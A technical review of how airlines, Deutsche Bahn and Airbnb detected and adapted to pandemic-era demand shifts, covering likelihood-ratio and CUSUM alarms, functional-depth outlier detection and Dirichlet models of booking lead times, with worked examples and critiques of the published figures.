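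Amadeus later tried to avoid the choice by splitting the forecast. Its method, Active Forecast Adjustment, keeps the seasonal and weekday patterns from the old history because the company expected those patterns to survive the pandemic. It re-estimates the total volume, the booking curve and customers' willingness to pay from live sales, by comparing actual with expected bookings across all future departure dates in a market. Pooling the dates reduces the noise. If customers book independently, bookings for a flight with an expected 4 in a week will typically vary by about 2, or 50%. For 400 such flights together, the expected number is 1,600 and the variation is about 40, or 2.5%. The volume estimate can therefore change quickly without following random variation.

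The split works only if the parts assumed to be stable stay stable. *Airline OR Innovations Soar During COVID-19 Recovery* (Garrow, Lurkin and Marla, 2022) cites work by Fiig and Wittman in which monthly and weekday patterns held through the pandemic. That is encouraging for a shock that hit most dates alike, but a border that closes in July and reopens in September would change the seasonal pattern itself.

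### Who stopped buying extras

*Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) examines a model that failed in use at an international airline. The airline used it to price ancillaries, the optional extras sold with a ticket, by predicting whether a customer would buy. Its AUC was 75% in training, on data from March to December 2019, and fell to 50% afterwards, which is no better than chance. The model could no longer rank customers by how likely they were to buy, whereas the Portuguese cancellation models could still rank bookings.

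The researchers wanted to know which customers had changed. They used five inputs: how far ahead the customer booked, length of stay, group size, flight duration, and whether the trip was one-way. Their first method, Fast Generalized Subset Scan, looks for covariate shift. It gives each new value a p-value, which measures how unusual the value would have been in the training data, and then searches for the group of bookings and inputs with the greatest excess of low p-values. For a group with *N* p-values, of which a share *q* fall below a threshold α, the score is

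*N* × [*q* ln(*q*/α) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − α))].

With 200 values and a threshold of 5%, chance alone would produce about 10 low p-values. Finding 12 gives a score of 0.2, and finding 60 gives 65.

The second method, causal forests, looks for concept drift. It treats the pandemic like a medical treatment and uses many decision trees to estimate how much the probability of a purchase differs between the two periods for customers with the same characteristics. Despite its name, the method can't establish here that a difference comes from customers' own preferences, because the airline changed its routes and schedules at the same time.

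Both methods found shifts in all five inputs. Customers booked later, travelled alone, bought one-way tickets and took shorter flights. Garg and colleagues also report a shift towards stays of zero days, which they interpret as a sign of indefinite stays and essential travel. But their data record every one-way ticket as a stay of zero days, so this may be the shift to one-way tickets counted a second time.

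The methods needed very different amounts of data from after the shock. The researchers trained the scan only on the year before March 2020, and it then needed just a batch of new bookings. They trained the causal forests on six months of pandemic data as well, from March to August, before testing them on September. An airline could therefore have run the scan in the first weeks, but it would have learned only that its customers looked different, not whether their willingness to buy had changed.

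The scan can also miss part of a shift. In a simulation, it marked 26% of the new records but missed the values where they were most concentrated, because the training data already contained a few like them. Garg and colleagues suggest running the scan continuously and starting the causal forests once the share of unusual bookings has stayed above a threshold for some time. They did not test this combination, and they do not report a false alarm rate or detection delay. Deepair, a company that sells pricing technology to airlines, funded the work.

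### What airlines have changed since

Airlines first added data that might change before bookings did. Alaska Airlines used web searches for "vaccine appointment" as a one-week leading indicator, and Air Canada saw waves of bookings a week or two after spikes in travel searches. Sabre, another supplier, said at one of the conferences that adding search data cut its average error in forecasting the size of 250 North American markets from 17.7% to 6.3%.

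Air Canada also had analysts review changes to the forecast before they affected prices. A machine learning model makes a second forecast, finds where it differs most from the traditional one, and recommends a correction that the analyst may accept, modify or ignore. On pre-pandemic data from 60 routes, this improved accuracy by more than 25% on average. During the pandemic the airline added invented demand scenarios to the training data, but Garrow and colleagues give no accuracy figure for that period.

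Vinod, a former chief scientist at Sabre, wanted airlines to rely less on forecasts for single flights and to watch revenue and sales across whole markets, with automatic alerts when they fell below plan. He acknowledged that nobody had yet shown the benefits in practice. Several airlines did not want to redesign their systems around an event as rare as the pandemic. United wrote in its 2022 slides that the pandemic's lessons would refine earlier plans but "not revolutionize" them.

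The adjustment method that Amadeus developed for the recovery has become a regular product. Writing for Amadeus, Torre (2025) reports in *The role of revenue management in modern airline retailing* that the Scandinavian airline SAS tried it on 92 routes and improved forecast accuracy by 30% over its pre-pandemic baseline. She doesn't say how SAS measured accuracy, and without a comparison over the same months, the gain could partly reflect demand being easier to predict. In the version updated in August 2026, she writes that forecasts combining historical or live data with outside sources are still under development. British Airways has chosen Amadeus's system.

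PROS still recommends censoring. Its system now ignores cancelled flights automatically if the schedule file marks them, and analysts can label a day of abnormal no-shows as bad data. For a route that stays open while demand collapses, Jander advises censoring the affected weeks and then raising the forecast modestly for the expected rebound. The analyst has to recognise the collapse, choose the weeks and guess the size of the rebound.

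## Statistical alarms for airline and railway analysts

Analysts have more flights than they can check by hand, so airlines use alerts that go off when bookings differ from the forecast by more than a fixed amount. These alerts sometimes go off when nothing has changed and sometimes fail to go off when demand has shifted. Gatti Pinheiro and colleagues at Amadeus proposed a statistical test that lets an airline choose the false alarm rate, the probability of an alert when nothing has changed.

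An alert might be set to trigger whenever bookings differ from the forecast by more than 10%. If customers book independently, a flight with 40 expected bookings has a standard deviation of about 6.3, so it will trigger the alert about half the time even if demand hasn't changed. A market with 10,000 expected bookings has a standard deviation of 100, or 1%, so a 5% shortfall almost certainly means that demand has changed, but it doesn't trigger the alert. No single percentage suits both cases, whereas a test with a set false alarm rate allows large percentage differences for the flight and only small ones for the market.

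### Testing bookings against the forecast and the price

The Amadeus detector starts from the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed bookings given the current forecast and the prices the airline offered. Prices matter because a revenue management system often responds to weak demand by opening cheaper fares, which keeps bookings up. Suppose the forecast is for two interested customers a day on a route, with half willing to pay €150 and 80% willing to pay €100. The airline should then expect one booking a day at €150 and 1.6 at €100. If it cuts the price to €100 and still gets one booking a day, an alert that counts only bookings will not go off, although demand is nearly 40% below the forecast.

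If customers act independently, the number of bookings follows a Poisson distribution. When the forecast is μ, the probability of *k* bookings is

e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!

Multiplying these probabilities over all flights and days gives the likelihood of the whole record. A likelihood-ratio test compares it with the likelihood under a different level of demand. If the alternative multiplies every forecast by *c*, most terms cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is

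*K* ln *c* + (1 − *c*) *M*,

where *K* is the actual and *M* the expected number of bookings. For example, an airline expects 280 bookings in a week and receives 224. With *c* = 0.8, the logarithm is 6.0, so these bookings are about 400 times as likely if demand has fallen by 20% as they are under the forecast. The detector raises an alert when the ratio passes a limit, and the airline sets the limit according to the false alarm rate it will accept. The same approach can test for a change in willingness to pay, which would reduce bookings at high prices more than at low ones.

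### Why a 20% fall can take a month to find

Gatti Pinheiro and colleagues give an example with 365 daily flights and a 20% fall in demand. After 50 days, bookings are only 4.3% below the forecast. The alarm time is 34 days at a false alarm rate of 1% and a power of 80%, where power is the probability that the detector alerts to a real change.

Both figures follow if one of the 365 flights departs on each day of the coming year and each flight normally sells 40 seats at a steady rate over the year before it departs. On average, the flights are halfway through their booking period when the shock comes, so they have 365 × 20 = 7,300 bookings. The airline expects 40 new bookings a day but now gets 32. After 50 days it has 400 fewer bookings than the 9,300 it expected, a shortfall of 4.3%. The shortfall looks small because customers made most of the bookings it has before demand fell.

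Random variation in 7,300 bookings has a standard deviation of about 85. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the alert should go off when bookings are 2.33 standard deviations below the forecast, or about 199 bookings short. To pass that limit with a probability of 80%, the average shortfall has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, about 271 bookings in all. At eight missing bookings a day, this takes 34 days. In general, the alarm time is approximately

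*t* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) *H* / (δ √(2*NB*)),

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the 2.33 and 0.84 from the error rates, *H* is the number of days each flight is on sale, δ is the fall in demand as a share, *N* is the number of flights and *B* is the normal number of bookings per flight. A fall twice as large takes half as long to find. Because the alarm time varies with the inverse square root of the number of flights, halving it that way takes four times as many flights. The formula ignores the extra random variation in bookings that arrive after the shock. Including it raises the result from 34 to about 37 days.

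For a single flight, the paper gives an alarm time of about a year, but its own relation gives roughly 650 days. Going from 365 flights to one multiplies 34 days by √365, or about 19. Since the flight is on sale for only a year, the alarm would usually come too late or not at all. Even if demand were 20% lower from the first day of sale, so that the flight sold about 32 seats instead of 40, a test with a 1% false alarm rate would detect the drop only about 12% of the time.

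Pooling flights solves this problem only when the shock affects most of them. If a conference centre closes and demand falls by 20% on a tenth of the 365 flights, the route loses 0.8 bookings a day instead of eight, and the alarm takes about ten times as long to sound.

A large pool also makes the test sensitive to ordinary forecast errors. Even without a shock, a forecast that was 3% too high all along would leave the 365 flights about 219 bookings short, which is enough to set off the alarm. An analyst would probably want to know about such an error too, but the alert alone would not show when the error began.

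### When most alerts are false

Gatti Pinheiro and colleagues suggest sending the test results to an alert centre, where analysts would see the markets that no longer fit their forecasts. At a 5% significance level, 5% of the markets in which nothing has changed will produce an alert. They mistakenly write that 5% of the alerts would be false, but that share also depends on how many markets have really changed (the base rate).

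Suppose an airline tests 1,000 markets and demand has changed in ten of them. A detector with 80% power finds eight of the ten. With a 5% false alarm rate, it also raises about 50 alerts among the 990 unchanged markets, so about 50 of its 58 alerts are false. A stricter test produces fewer false alerts but takes longer to find a change. The table applies the alarm-time formula to the 20% fall on 365 flights.

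| False alarm rate | Alarm time | False alerts among all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 days | 50 of 58 |
| 1% | 34 days | 10 of 18 |
| 0.1% | 42 days | 1 of 9 |

Moving from the 5% test to the 0.1% test delays detection by about two weeks but removes nearly all the false alerts. An analyst with time to check ten markets might well prefer the stricter test. If a pandemic has changed demand in 900 of the 1,000 markets, even the 5% test produces 720 true alerts and only five false ones, but by then the change is obvious without a detector.

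These figures are for a single test of each market. If the airline repeats the test every morning, each unchanged market has many chances to trigger a false alert. Thirty independent tests, each with a 1% false-alert rate, would produce at least one false alert in 26% of unchanged markets. Successive mornings share most of their data, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 1%.

### Running totals for bookings and cancellations

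Much of the 34-day delay comes from counting bookings made before the shock, which add random variation but no evidence of it. The airline doesn't know the date of the shock, but if it did and counted only later bookings, it would expect 40 a day, receive 32, and need little more than six days to reach the same error rates.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, deals with this by keeping a running total of the evidence and starting again whenever the total falls below zero. Each day it adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that day's count:

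new total = max(0, old total + *x* ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)).

Here *x* is the day's count, λ₀ is the normal daily average and λ₁ is the average after a change of the size the airline wants to detect. The restarts keep a long calm period from outweighing a few bad days. With a threshold of 5, a CUSUM tuned to the 20% fall in bookings would typically raise an alarm after about six days. The comparison with 34 days is not exact, because a CUSUM runs continuously and has no single false alarm rate, but it suggests an airline could detect the change much sooner.

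The same method works for cancellations, which the Amadeus model leaves out. The omission is serious because a wave of cancellations can empty flights months ahead while new bookings are still coming in slowly. Suppose 15 cancellations a day are normal and the CUSUM is tuned to detect a 20% rise, to 18 a day. A normal day changes the total by 15 × ln 1.2 − 3, or about −0.27, so the total stays near zero. A day with 60 cancellations adds 7.9 and passes the threshold of 5 at once. At 18 cancellations a day, the total grows by 0.28 daily, so the alarm comes after about 18 days.

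If daily counts are independent and follow the Poisson distribution, the average time between false alarms is at least e⁵, or about 148 days, for one market. Across 1,000 markets, there could be as many as seven false alarms a day. With a threshold of 9, there would be at most about one every eight days. At 18 cancellations a day, the alarm would then take 32 days to go off, but at 60 a day it would still go off on the second day. Raising the threshold therefore adds little delay in a large shock. Group bookings weaken these guarantees, since one tour operator can cancel 45 seats in a morning.

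A more recent family of alarms, conformal test martingales, does not assume a particular distribution. Vladimir Vovk and others developed them to test whether data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Each day gets a p-value, the share of days so far that were at least as unusual. If the days are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The analyst then places an imaginary bet that small values will come up too often. For example, the analyst can start with €1 and multiply the capital each day by 0.5/√*p*. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by five, so three such days in a row turn €1 into €125. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the capital unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

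If nothing changes, the probability that the capital ever reaches €100 is at most 1%, however often an analyst checks it. This is a stronger guarantee than a 1% false alarm rate for each test. But the bet loses about 18% of its capital on a typical quiet day, so after a calm year it has practically nothing left to react with. Versions for continuous use therefore restart, as a CUSUM does, and lose the lifetime guarantee. Booking data are also far from exchangeable, because demand changes with the weekday and season. An airline would have to run the method on its forecast errors, which would have to be free of such patterns. There don't seem to be any published tests from 2025 or 2026 of this method on airline or railway bookings.

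### One unusual departure among many

A trade fair or a football match may change demand for one train without affecting the rest of the week. Rennie and colleagues look for these departures by comparing their booking curves with those of other departures. They treat each curve as a single object, so a departure can stand out for the shape of its curve as well as for its total bookings.

Their measure, functional depth, is high for curves near the middle of the group and low for curves at the edge. In its simplest form, the depth of a curve on a given day is the share of curves at or above it or the share at or below it, whichever is smaller. Among 25 curves, the middle one has a depth of 13/25, or 0.52, and the highest has a depth of 1/25, or 0.04. Functional depth is the average of these daily depths over the booking period. If a train sells hardly any tickets until the last fortnight and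 then fills up as usual, its final total is ordinary, but its curve lies at the bottom of the group for most of the period, so its functional depth is low.

To set the depth below which a booking curve counts as unusual, Rennie and colleagues draw 1,000 new samples from the curves. Curves with high depth are more likely to be drawn, so unusual departures have little influence. They smooth the sampled curves, find the 1st percentile of depth in each sample, and use the median of these values as the threshold. They then remove the curves below it, recalculate the depths of the rest, and repeat until no curve falls below the threshold.

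A departure still on sale has an unfinished curve, so the researchers project the rest with ARIMA and calculate the depth of the observed and projected parts together. ARIMA is a standard forecasting method that extends a series from its own past values and errors. The projection uses no new information about the departure, but it spreads the curves further apart, so a departure with an unusual rate of sales stands out sooner. With the projection, the method also flags more departures. The extra alerts don't fully explain its better results, because it also did better when the researchers compared the methods over a range of thresholds.

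In the simulations, a train or plane with 200 seats received an average of 240 requests, and 5% of departures had abnormal demand, either 12.5% or 25% above or below normal. Leisure travellers mostly booked early and business travellers late. The researchers scored each method by its balanced classification rate, the average of the share of abnormal departures it flags and the share of ordinary departures it does not flag. All methods did poorly at the start of the booking period, which was divided into 30 intervals, because there were few bookings to compare. From about 21 intervals before departure, the scores for functional depth rose quickly towards 1, well ahead of those for simpler methods. Projecting the curves helped most between 20 and 10 intervals before departure, when an analyst still has time to act.

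Simple methods found falls in demand more easily than rises, because extra customers don't show up in the bookings once the fares they want are closed. Functional depth found both about equally well, since a booking curve could stand out before the cheap fares closed. Leisure travellers who booked much later than usual were easy to spot because the early part of the curve was almost empty. Business travellers who booked slightly earlier than usual were much harder to spot, and the projection helped considerably in that case.

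The scores for changes in volume look too good, however. They were nearly the same for shifts of 12.5% and 25%, even though a 12.5% increase only raises average demand from 240 requests to 270, which overlaps with ordinary demand. Someone who knew the exact demand for every departure and drew the line at 255, halfway between the two averages, would classify only about 83% of each kind correctly. The shape of the booking curve wouldn't help, because the simulation raises or lowers requests by the same proportion throughout the booking period. For 5% shifts the same calculation gives 65%, but the reported score reaches about 0.75. The paper's main text does not explain the difference, and the method would probably find fewer moderate shifts in practice.

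The balanced score also leaves out the base rate. Suppose a method flags 90% of abnormal departures and leaves 90% of ordinary ones alone, for a score of 0.9. If 50 of 1,000 departures are abnormal, it would raise 45 true alerts and 95 false ones.

### From 66 flagged trains to a ranked list

Rennie and colleagues then applied functional depth to 1,387 complete booking curves from Deutsche Bahn, the main German railway company. The curves all covered the same departure time and stretch of line, starting 91 days before departure. They first removed the usual differences between weekdays and adjusted for trains that had gone on sale late because of timetable changes. The method flagged 66 curves, about 5%. Thirty coincided with known events such as public holidays, and the other 36 did not.

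The company's experts reviewed the results and said most of the flagged trains would have benefited from a correction. This is encouraging, but they were judging with hindsight and knew which trains the method had flagged. Nobody had a list of all the trains with abnormal demand, so the study can't show how many the method missed. Some of the 36 may be false alarms, because a cut-off at the lowest 1% would flag about 14 of 1,387 curves even if all of them were ordinary.

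Most rail passengers travel over several legs, the stretches between neighbouring stops. In November 2019, only 7% of Deutsche Bahn's long-distance passengers booked a single leg, and almost half booked five or more. An event at one end of a line can therefore raise bookings on every leg leading to it, but the increase on each leg may be hard to see among bookings for other journeys. In *Outlier detection in network revenue management*, Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues (2021) combine the evidence from related legs.

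The method first groups neighbouring legs whose bookings have a correlation of at least 0.5. For each leg of a departure, it then calculates how far the depth lies below the threshold, as a share of the threshold, and adds up the shares. Legs above the threshold count as zero, so they can't cancel out the evidence from the others. If the threshold is 0.20 and a train has depths of 0.10 and 0.15 on two legs, the shares are 0.50 and 0.25, and the train's total is 0.75. Trains with higher totals rank higher on the alert list.

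To make the totals easier to read, the researchers fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, and convert each total into a severity between 0 and 1. The top train on one Deutsche Bahn list, from 11 May 2019, had a severity of 0.985, meaning its total was higher than about 98.5% of those expected among flagged trains. An analyst could easily misread 0.985 as a 98.5% probability that demand was abnormal.

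Ranking matters because analysts have so little time. Deutsche Bahn's experts estimate that they can reasonably adjust less than 1% of forecasts. On a group of four legs, the method flagged 40 of 359 departures, or 11%, while 1% would be three or four. In simulations with 500 departures, five of them with abnormal demand, the train at the top of the list was almost always one of the five. To find the same number of abnormal departures, the method needed about 30 alerts, while an alternative based on summary features of the curves needed about 250. Demand changes of 10% were hard to detect, but falls of 50% or more were almost always near the top of the list. The researchers made the task easier than it would be in practice by reducing the variance of abnormal demand by 80% so that it would stand out.

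The most severe cases are not necessarily the most informative. Known events or holidays accounted for 23 of the 40 flagged departures, but seven of the ten most severe. An analyst who started with the most severe cases would spend much of their time on dates already in the calendar. Removing these dates from the list, or entering them in the forecast beforehand, would leave more time for unexpected events.

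### What a correct alert is worth

Rennie and colleagues estimated what correcting a forecast is worth by simulating the best case, in which the system has the correct forecast from the start. They used two common pricing rules, EMSRb and EMSRb-MR. EMSRb extends Littlewood's rule to several fares. EMSRb-MR also allows for customers who buy the cheapest available ticket even though they would have paid more. The table shows the average change in revenue from replacing the wrong forecast with the right one.

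| Pricing rule | Demand 25% below forecast | 12.5% below | 12.5% above | 25% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMSRb | +7.5% | +3.6% | −2.5% | −4.2% |
| EMSRb-MR | +6.9% | +4.4% | +3.3% | +7.4% |

With EMSRb, correcting the forecast reduces revenue when demand is higher than expected, because the rule already holds back too many seats for high-fare passengers and a low forecast offsets this. An airline using EMSRb could therefore earn less after some alerts, even with a perfect detector. The gains from correction also depend on how high forecast demand is relative to capacity. With EMSRb-MR and demand 25% below forecast, correcting the forecast raised revenue by 2.3% when the forecast was for 90% of capacity and by 16.2% when it was for 150%.

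In a further simulation, analysts corrected the forecast only after an alert. The gain was highest fairly early in the booking period, when enough bookings had arrived to detect the change but enough seats were left to sell at better prices. The simulated analysts always recognised false alarms and chose the right correction, so the results are an upper limit. Evidence from real analysts is scarce, though Rennie and colleagues cite a study at US Airways that credited analysts with about 3% of the additional revenue earned during the study.

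On a railway network, correcting a forecast can be worse than leaving it alone. Rennie and colleagues simulated a four-leg line on which the railway can see that bookings have risen on a leg, but not which journeys caused the rise. When the extra passengers were travelling the whole line, adjusting the forecasts for that journey and for each single leg earned 87% of the additional revenue that a perfect correction would have brought. But when they were travelling only one leg, adjusting every journey that included that leg earned less than making no adjustment, because it also changed the forecasts for legs with normal demand.

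Airlines often justify better forecasting with a rule about revenue, but versions of the rule differ. Bierhuizen (2021), in a master's thesis, credits Lee (1990) with the finding that a 10% improvement in forecast accuracy can raise revenue on high-demand flights by 0.5% to 3%. *Average booking curves draw exponential functions* gives the same revenue range for a 20% improvement and applies it to airline ticket sales in general. If both improvement figures come from the same study, one of them is wrong. The limit to high-demand flights matters because holding seats back has little value on a plane that will leave half empty.

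Amadeus's figures for its Active Forecast Adjustment at SAS raise similar questions. The company's case study, *Innovative airline revenue management forecasting gives SAS 30% enhanced accuracy*, covers 922 routes with 91% of the airline's demand, whereas the later article by Torre mentions 92 routes. The case study measures the 30% gain in accuracy against a "COVID-19 baseline", which suggests a comparison with forecasts made during the pandemic. It estimates a revenue gain of 1%, but also cites Amadeus research in which a 10% improvement in accuracy can lead to a 1% gain in revenue, which would imply about 3% for SAS. An SAS vice president quoted in the study expects the long-run improvement in accuracy to settle at 10% to 15%, with a revenue gain of about 1%. All of these estimates come from Amadeus and SAS.

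### Shocks that the detectors would miss

The Amadeus test suits a lasting change across a whole market. It can miss a concert that fills one flight, because that flight is a tiny part of the pool. Functional depth can find the flight, but it is less suitable when a shock hits every departure at once. The first disrupted flights would stand out against older ones, and the analyst would receive many separate alerts with a single cause. As more disrupted flights entered the comparison, they would stop looking unusual. If they made up half of the curves, the method would have no basis for classifying either half as abnormal.

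An airline could run both alarms and first remove any change that affects the whole market, so that the comparison of individual flights detects only the remaining changes. Neither paper tests this combination. The airline would also need a separate alarm for cancellations, because the simulated passengers in both studies only make bookings. None of these alarms would detect no-shows before departure, which is a particular problem for overbooking.

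Some newer systems are designed to reduce forecast errors instead of reporting them. Amadeus describes a hybrid forecast in which an AI model learns the patterns that a conventional forecast misses. But the AI model can learn only from past errors, so the airline would still need an alarm in the first days of a border closure.

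## Airbnb's forecasts of when guests will travel

Airbnb, the online platform for renting homes and rooms, earns its fees when guests travel, which can be months after they book. To forecast its revenue, it has to predict both how much guests will book and when they will travel. Before the pandemic, its models learned the two together and forecast trips more or less directly. Harrison Katz, who leads finance data science at Airbnb, writes in *What COVID did to our forecasting models* that this stopped working in March 2020. According to Katz, the number of bookings swung with each lockdown and reopening, the time between booking and travel changed, and cancellation rates rose and became much harder to predict. When a region reopened, people booked trips for the following week. When a new variant arrived, last-minute bookings dried up, but some guests still booked far ahead.

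### Forecasting volume and timing separately

Airbnb now makes two forecasts and multiplies them. One predicts the number of bookings by the date guests make them. The other predicts what share of those bookings will be for travel in the same month, the next month and so on.

Suppose guests normally make 1,000 bookings a month, with 50% for the same month, 30% for the next month and 20% for the month after that. June then has 1,000 trips, of which 500 were booked in June, 300 in May and 200 in April. Now suppose a shock in June cuts new bookings to 600 a month and changes the shares to 70%, 20% and 10%. June has 420 + 300 + 200 = 920 trips, July has 420 + 120 + 200 = 740, and August has 600. A forecast with the right number of bookings but the old shares would give 800 trips for June and 680 for July. It would be right again in August, when all the trips come from months with 600 bookings,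 so wrong shares cause the largest errors while the number of bookings is changing.

A model that uses only trip counts could easily attribute the June total to the wrong cause. June would also have had 920 trips if bookings had fallen only to 840 and the shares had stayed the same, but July would then have had 872 trips instead of 740. The booking records distinguish these two cases already in June, because they contain both the number of new bookings and their travel dates.

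The multiplication still gives the number of trips booked, including some that guests will cancel. If guests cancel 40% of the 500 June trips they booked in April and May, only 720 of the 920 trips remain. Katz acknowledges that cancellations made everything harder but leaves them out, so the method he describes handles two of the three changes. He calls the separation the most valuable design decision of the pandemic, though he doesn't compare its accuracy with the old direct forecast's.

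### Keeping the shares positive and summing to one

If Airbnb forecast each share separately, it might get 55%, 32% and 20%, which would predict 1,070 trips from 1,000 bookings. The forecast for a very small share could also be negative.

A Dirichlet distribution avoids both problems because it describes whole sets of shares. One way to draw from it is to take a random positive number for each bucket from a gamma distribution and divide each number by their total. The resulting shares are always positive and sum to one. The distribution has an average for each share and a concentration, which determines how closely the shares stay to their averages. A share that averages 20% has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points at a concentration of 100 and about 1.3 points at a concentration of 1,000.

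Airbnb's model, B-DARMA, forecasts how these averages move over time. It works with logarithms of the ratios between shares. If 50% of bookings are for the same month and 20% for two months later, the ratio is 2.5 and its logarithm is 0.92. The model predicts these logarithms from their recent values, its own recent errors, the trend and the season. Any logarithm it predicts, positive or negative, converts back into a positive ratio, so the model can't produce an impossible set of shares.

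### The same average with a different shape

To measure how much lead times have changed, Airbnb uses the normalised L1 distance. If *p*(*d*) and *q*(*d*) are the shares of bookings made *d* days ahead in two periods, the distance is

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*(*d*) − *q*(*d*)|.

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A distance of 0.3 means that 30% of the bookings would have to move to other lead times to turn one distribution into the other.

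For example, 25% of a hotel's guests book 10 days ahead, 50% book 40 days ahead and 25% book 70 days ahead. A year later the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. The average and median lead times are 40 days in both years, but the distance between the two years' distributions is ½ × (0.15 + 0.30 + 0.15) = 0.30.

This change would badly mislead a hotel that forecasts from its old booking curve. Suppose 100 guests will eventually book. Sixty days before arrival, 40 have booked. Under the old curve, 25% of guests would have booked by then, so the hotel forecasts 160. Twenty days before arrival, 60 have booked. The old curve puts that point at 75%, so the forecast falls to 80. The hotel would go from expecting far too many guests to too few, although the average lead time hadn't changed.

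The distance *D* also limits how wrong such a forecast can be. If the old curve predicts that a share *C* of bookings will be in by a given day, the true share can't differ from *C* by more than *D*, so the relative error is at most *D*/*C*. Katz, Savage and Coles (2025), in *Lead Times in Flux*, derive a different limit that shrinks to zero as the travel date approaches. However, they assume that the change is spread evenly over all lead times, which isn't true of a surge in last-minute bookings. Suppose 10% of guests used to book on the last day of a 30-day booking period and 30% do now, which is a distance of 0.2. With one day to go, the forecast is 22% too low, while the maximum error under their formula is only 1.5%.

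The distance also ignores how far bookings have moved, so guests who book one day later count as much as guests who book three months later. In practice it is never quite zero, because random variation makes any two samples differ. If lead times average 45 days and tail off gradually, two samples of 1,000 bookings from the same distribution will typically be more than 0.2 apart when each day is counted separately, while two samples of 100,000 will be about 0.02 apart.

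### Four American cities, 2018 to 2022

Katz, Savage and Coles of Airbnb compared each month's check-ins with those in the same month of 2018, both for stays in Austin, Boston, Miami and San Francisco and for trips by people from those cities. They weighted bookings by the number of nights. In 2019, the distance from 2018 was typically only about 0.03 to 0.05. The table shows the average lead time in days for stays in each city.

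| City | Domestic 2018 | Domestic 2020 | Domestic 2022 | International 2018 | International 2020 | International 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44 | 46 | 49 | 60 | 77 | 50 |
| Boston | 47 | 59 | 65 | 61 | 95 | 70 |
| Miami | 39 | 39 | 43 | 61 | 78 | 50 |
| San Francisco | 52 | 54 | 61 | 67 | 93 | 64 |

Miami's domestic guests are the clearest case of a change that the average doesn't show. Their average lead time was 39 days in both 2018 and 2020, but the distance rose to around 0.11. In San Francisco, the average rose by only two days, while the mean monthly distance exceeded 0.16. The median there would also have shown the change, since it fell from 37 to 32 days.

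International lead times rose sharply in 2020, probably because the study groups bookings by check-in month. Many people due to travel in spring 2020 had booked before the pandemic, and the usual late bookings never came. This would raise the average lead time for those months even if nobody planned further ahead. In a later Airbnb dataset, lead times shortened sharply at the same point.

The researchers describe the years after 2020 as a partial recovery, with lead times settling into a new shape. This fits international travel fairly well. For international stays in Boston, the median monthly distance from 2018 jumped from 0.05 in 2019 to 0.34 in 2020. International distances then fell across the cities but generally stayed above their earlier levels. Domestic travel recovered less. San Francisco's median distance stayed at 0.11 to 0.12 after 2020, and Boston's rose from 0.10 in 2020 to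 0.15 in 2022. Domestic guests in all four cities booked further ahead on average in 2022 than in 2018, so the new shape wasn't simply a move towards late booking.

Some of the increase may have other causes. The study has only one ordinary year to compare with 2018, so it can't show how far lead times would have drifted by 2022 without a pandemic. International bookings also became scarce in 2020, and random variation in smaller samples increases the distance. The large change in Boston's average lead time suggests much of the shift there was real, but the distance alone would overstate it.

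An alarm that compared each year with the previous one, instead of with 2018, would go off when the shock arrived and again when it faded. Measured this way, the distance for international stays in Boston was 0.33 in 2020 and 0.39 in 2021. The 2021 figure partly reflects a return towards normal, because its baseline was 2020.

Katz writes that Airbnb now uses the distance to detect changes long before they appear in averages, but he gives no detection times. The four-city study couldn't measure them, because the lead times for a check-in month are complete only when the month is over. Katz and colleagues propose an earlier check that would compare the bookings received by, say, 30 days before arrival with the usual pattern at that point. They haven't tested it, and their formula adds up lead times from 0 to 30 days, although all bookings received by then have lead times of 30 days or more.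 Grouping bookings by the date guests make them is simpler, because all the lead times for a week's new bookings are known by the end of that week. A manager could then compare them with the usual pattern.

### A shift that takes several months

Airbnb first tried to adapt its share forecasts with dummy variables, which mark a period as unusual so that the model estimates a separate effect for it. Katz reports that this fitted the past well but forecast badly. Every lockdown, reopening and variant needed its own variable, and the estimates for one didn't help the model predict the effect of the next.

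*Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (Katz, 2026) presents the replacement, which adds a gradual shift to the Dirichlet model. The shift's direction determines which shares grow and which shrink, and its amplitude determines by how much. A logistic gate, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, gives the fraction of the shift that has happened so far.

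In the three-bucket example, the shares start at 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose the full shift doubles the weight of same-month trips and halves the weight of trips two months away. After rescaling to total 100%, the shares become 71%, 21% and 7%. If the gate is at 0.5, the shift multiplies and divides by √2 instead of 2, and the shares become 62%, 26% and 12%.

The gate is based on the logistic function

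*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−κ(*t* − τ))),

rescaled so that it is exactly zero before the break. Here *t* is the month, τ sets when the change happens and κ sets how quickly. If κ is 1 and τ is two months after the last normal month, 17% of the shift has happened after one month, 43% after two, 69% after three and 86% after four. A dummy variable would apply all of it in the first month.

Katz tested the model on monthly lead-time shares from four world regions, starting in January 2014. The shares were divided into ten buckets, from the same month to nine or more months ahead. For each month from July 2020 to January 2021, he fitted three models to the earlier data and forecast the shares, which gave 28 forecasts one month ahead and eight forecasts six months ahead. One model had no break, another had a single dummy variable for all months from March 2020, and the third had the gradual shift. The error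 in the table is the Aitchison distance, which compares the ratios between shares. Coverage refers to 80% prediction intervals.

| Model | Error, 1 month ahead | Error, 6 months ahead | Coverage, 1 month ahead | Coverage, 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.209 | 1.067 | 53.6% | 43.8% |
| Dummy variable | 0.932 | 0.664 | 66.1% | 56.3% |
| Gradual shift | 0.921 | 0.768 | 79.6% | 75.0% |

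Katz's company post gives the fall in error one month ahead as 31% in the text and 24% under a table. The 24% matches the paper's figures, which show a fall from 1.209 to 0.921. The post also extends the test to March 2021 and reports coverage of about 71% for the dummy variable, while the paper's data end in January 2021 and it reports 66%. The post may be based on an earlier version.

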